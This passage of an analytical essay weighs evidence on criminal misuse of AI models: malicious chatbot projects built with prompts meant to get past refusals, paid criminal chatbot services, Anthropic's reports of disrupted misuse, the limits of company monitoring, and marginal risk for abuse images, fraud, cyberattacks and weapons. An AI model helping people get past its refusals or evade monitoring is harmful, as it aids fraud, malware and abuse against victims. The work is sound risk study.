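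The researchers also found 198 malicious projects on two public platforms for building chatbots. The projects used four closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and one open model that hobbyists had made for role-play. Nearly all of them used prompts designed to get past refusals. The role-play model is a documented link between adult or role-play communities and malicious tools, but criminals could also use prompts to misuse the four commercial models. The platforms determined which models were available, so the projects are weak evidence of what criminals ran on their own computers.

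According to advertisements that Lin and colleagues cite, the best-known service of that period ran on an early model from EleutherAI. If the advertisements were accurate, neither role-play demand nor guardrail removal explains that service, because the model was general-purpose and never had guardrails.

The researchers paid for access to this service and two others but never received access to any of them. The seller of this service still took in $28,325 in cryptocurrency in about two months. Revenue like this would normally be good evidence that criminals found a service useful, but some of it may have come from criminals who were defrauded.

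Criminals had good reason to move towards open models after those three services stopped working, and the later forum guides are consistent with that. The two studies used different searches and definitions, so their totals can't show how large any such move was.

### What AI companies see and what they miss

More recent evidence about closed models comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to exploit software flaws. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reported that the company also blocked research that could have supported biological weapons.

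In these cases, determined people misused closed models despite guardrails and monitoring. We can't estimate how common such misuse is from these cases, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and describes them as atypical.

A broader analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had linked to misuse. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3 percent used AI to write malware, and 6.5 percent used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. The use of AI for phishing had declined. The percentages apply only to these accounts, not to Anthropic's users or cybercriminals in general.

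Anthropic scored each offender from 0 to 100 based on the person's apparent threat, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Including the model's contribution is sensible because a skilled spy who asks an easy question may be dangerous but gain little from the answer.

Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse of only its own models and that sophisticated offenders may choose open ones to avoid detection. Stolen access is also hard to count, because a thief's requests may look like the account owner's. So comparing recorded cases can't establish whether criminals more often use uncensored open models or gain improper access to closed ones.

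Such a comparison could be misleading. Suppose 4,000 criminals use closed models and another 4,000 use open ones. If companies detect 20 percent of the first group (800 people) and researchers detect 1 percent of the second (40 people), closed models would appear to be 20 times as popular with criminals, although the two groups are the same size.

Even a reliable count of offenders would not show the risk per user of uncensored models, because nobody knows how many people run them at home. 10a Labs classed 25 percent of public applications as malicious, but that figure is a share of programs, many of which may have few users, so it can't be used as a rate of misuse.

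Other biases inflate the apparent danger. Sellers exaggerate what their chatbots can do, and researchers who search for terms associated with crime will find more of it. Misuse is also undercounted, because someone who loses money to a convincing email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone which model. Abuse images are an exception because trained analysts can examine the images themselves. This is one reason the evidence about images is much stronger than the evidence about fraud.

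### What the models added

An offender who used an uncensored model might have done equal harm without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step way to estimate marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what was already possible. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely offenders, then describes the risk and the defences that existed without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different threats against these steps and judged six incomplete.

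The table applies the same comparison to the misuse recorded since then. The final column rates the evidence that people have been harmed, not how bad the harm could be.

| Misuse | What offenders could already do | What an uncensored open model adds | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children or non-consenting adults | Share real photographs, edit pictures or swap faces | New images of a chosen person, with little skill and no supervision | Strong |
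| Fraud and simple malware | Reuse old scams, buy malware or deceive a closed model | Private help that no company can withdraw | Moderate |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Read published research or consult closed models | Fewer refusals, with answers of uncertain quality | Thin |

Non-consensual sexualized images were a problem before open models, but Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models add considerable marginal risk. An earlier service they cite used simpler methods to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Open models can also produce new scenes of a particular person, and people without editing skills can use a model once someone else has adapted it. Because many image models run on a phone or laptop, Kapoor and colleagues thought it unrealistic to stop general models from spreading, but feasible to act against variants made specifically for abuse.

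The comparison is harder for images of children because so much illegal photographic material already exists. AI images were only about 1 percent of those the IWF recorded in 2025. But offenders can use AI to create new abuse images of known victims, or of children who never appeared in abuse photographs. This is a serious additional harm even if the total number of abuse images hardly changes.

There is good evidence that criminals want and pay for AI tools for fraud and simple malware, but little evidence of how much more they steal as a result. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' 2024 study cost from less than $5 to $199, compared with $399 for one conventional piece of malware, though the malware was a finished program and the chatbots only helped to write one. The researchers tested whether code compiled and escaped common scanners, how well some of the attack code worked, and how easily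 the phishing content fooled people. These tests don't show how much criminals gained from real victims. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that defences such as email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

More advanced cyberattacks have changed since early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for automatically finding software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no criminals who had done this successfully. By June 2026, cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, were warning that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets their warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive tools from malicious people.

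The risk from open models in cyberattacks has therefore probably grown, but this does little to support the claim about adult demand. Kapoor and colleagues ask what open models add to older technology and closed models, whereas the claim depends on the narrower question of what role-play users' money and work add to open models that companies would have released anyway. The most capable open models already attempt many technical attacks without modification, so a skilled attacker may gain almost nothing from the uncensored ecosystem. A less skilled criminal with an ordinary laptop has more to gain, because a small quantized model that doesn't refuse may be the only private help available.

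There is little evidence that uncensored open models have contributed to harm from biological or other mass-casualty weapons, and nobody has publicly traced such an attack to one. The attempts Anthropic blocked involved its own closed models. They show that some people seek help with dangerous biology, but they don't show that those people could have succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues argued that information was already available online and might not be the main obstacle. The later laboratory trial fits that argument, since AI did not significantly help beginners finish the core tasks.

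The absence of recorded attacks is good evidence that none has succeeded, since an attack that killed many people would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about failed attempts, which could leave no trace outside someone's home, and about the risk from stronger open models that have appeared since the trial. Waiting for a convincing record of harm would be a poor way to measure the risk of mass-casualty weapons, because one success would be a catastrophe. With fraud, a small increase in success might eventually show up in the losses of thousands of victims.
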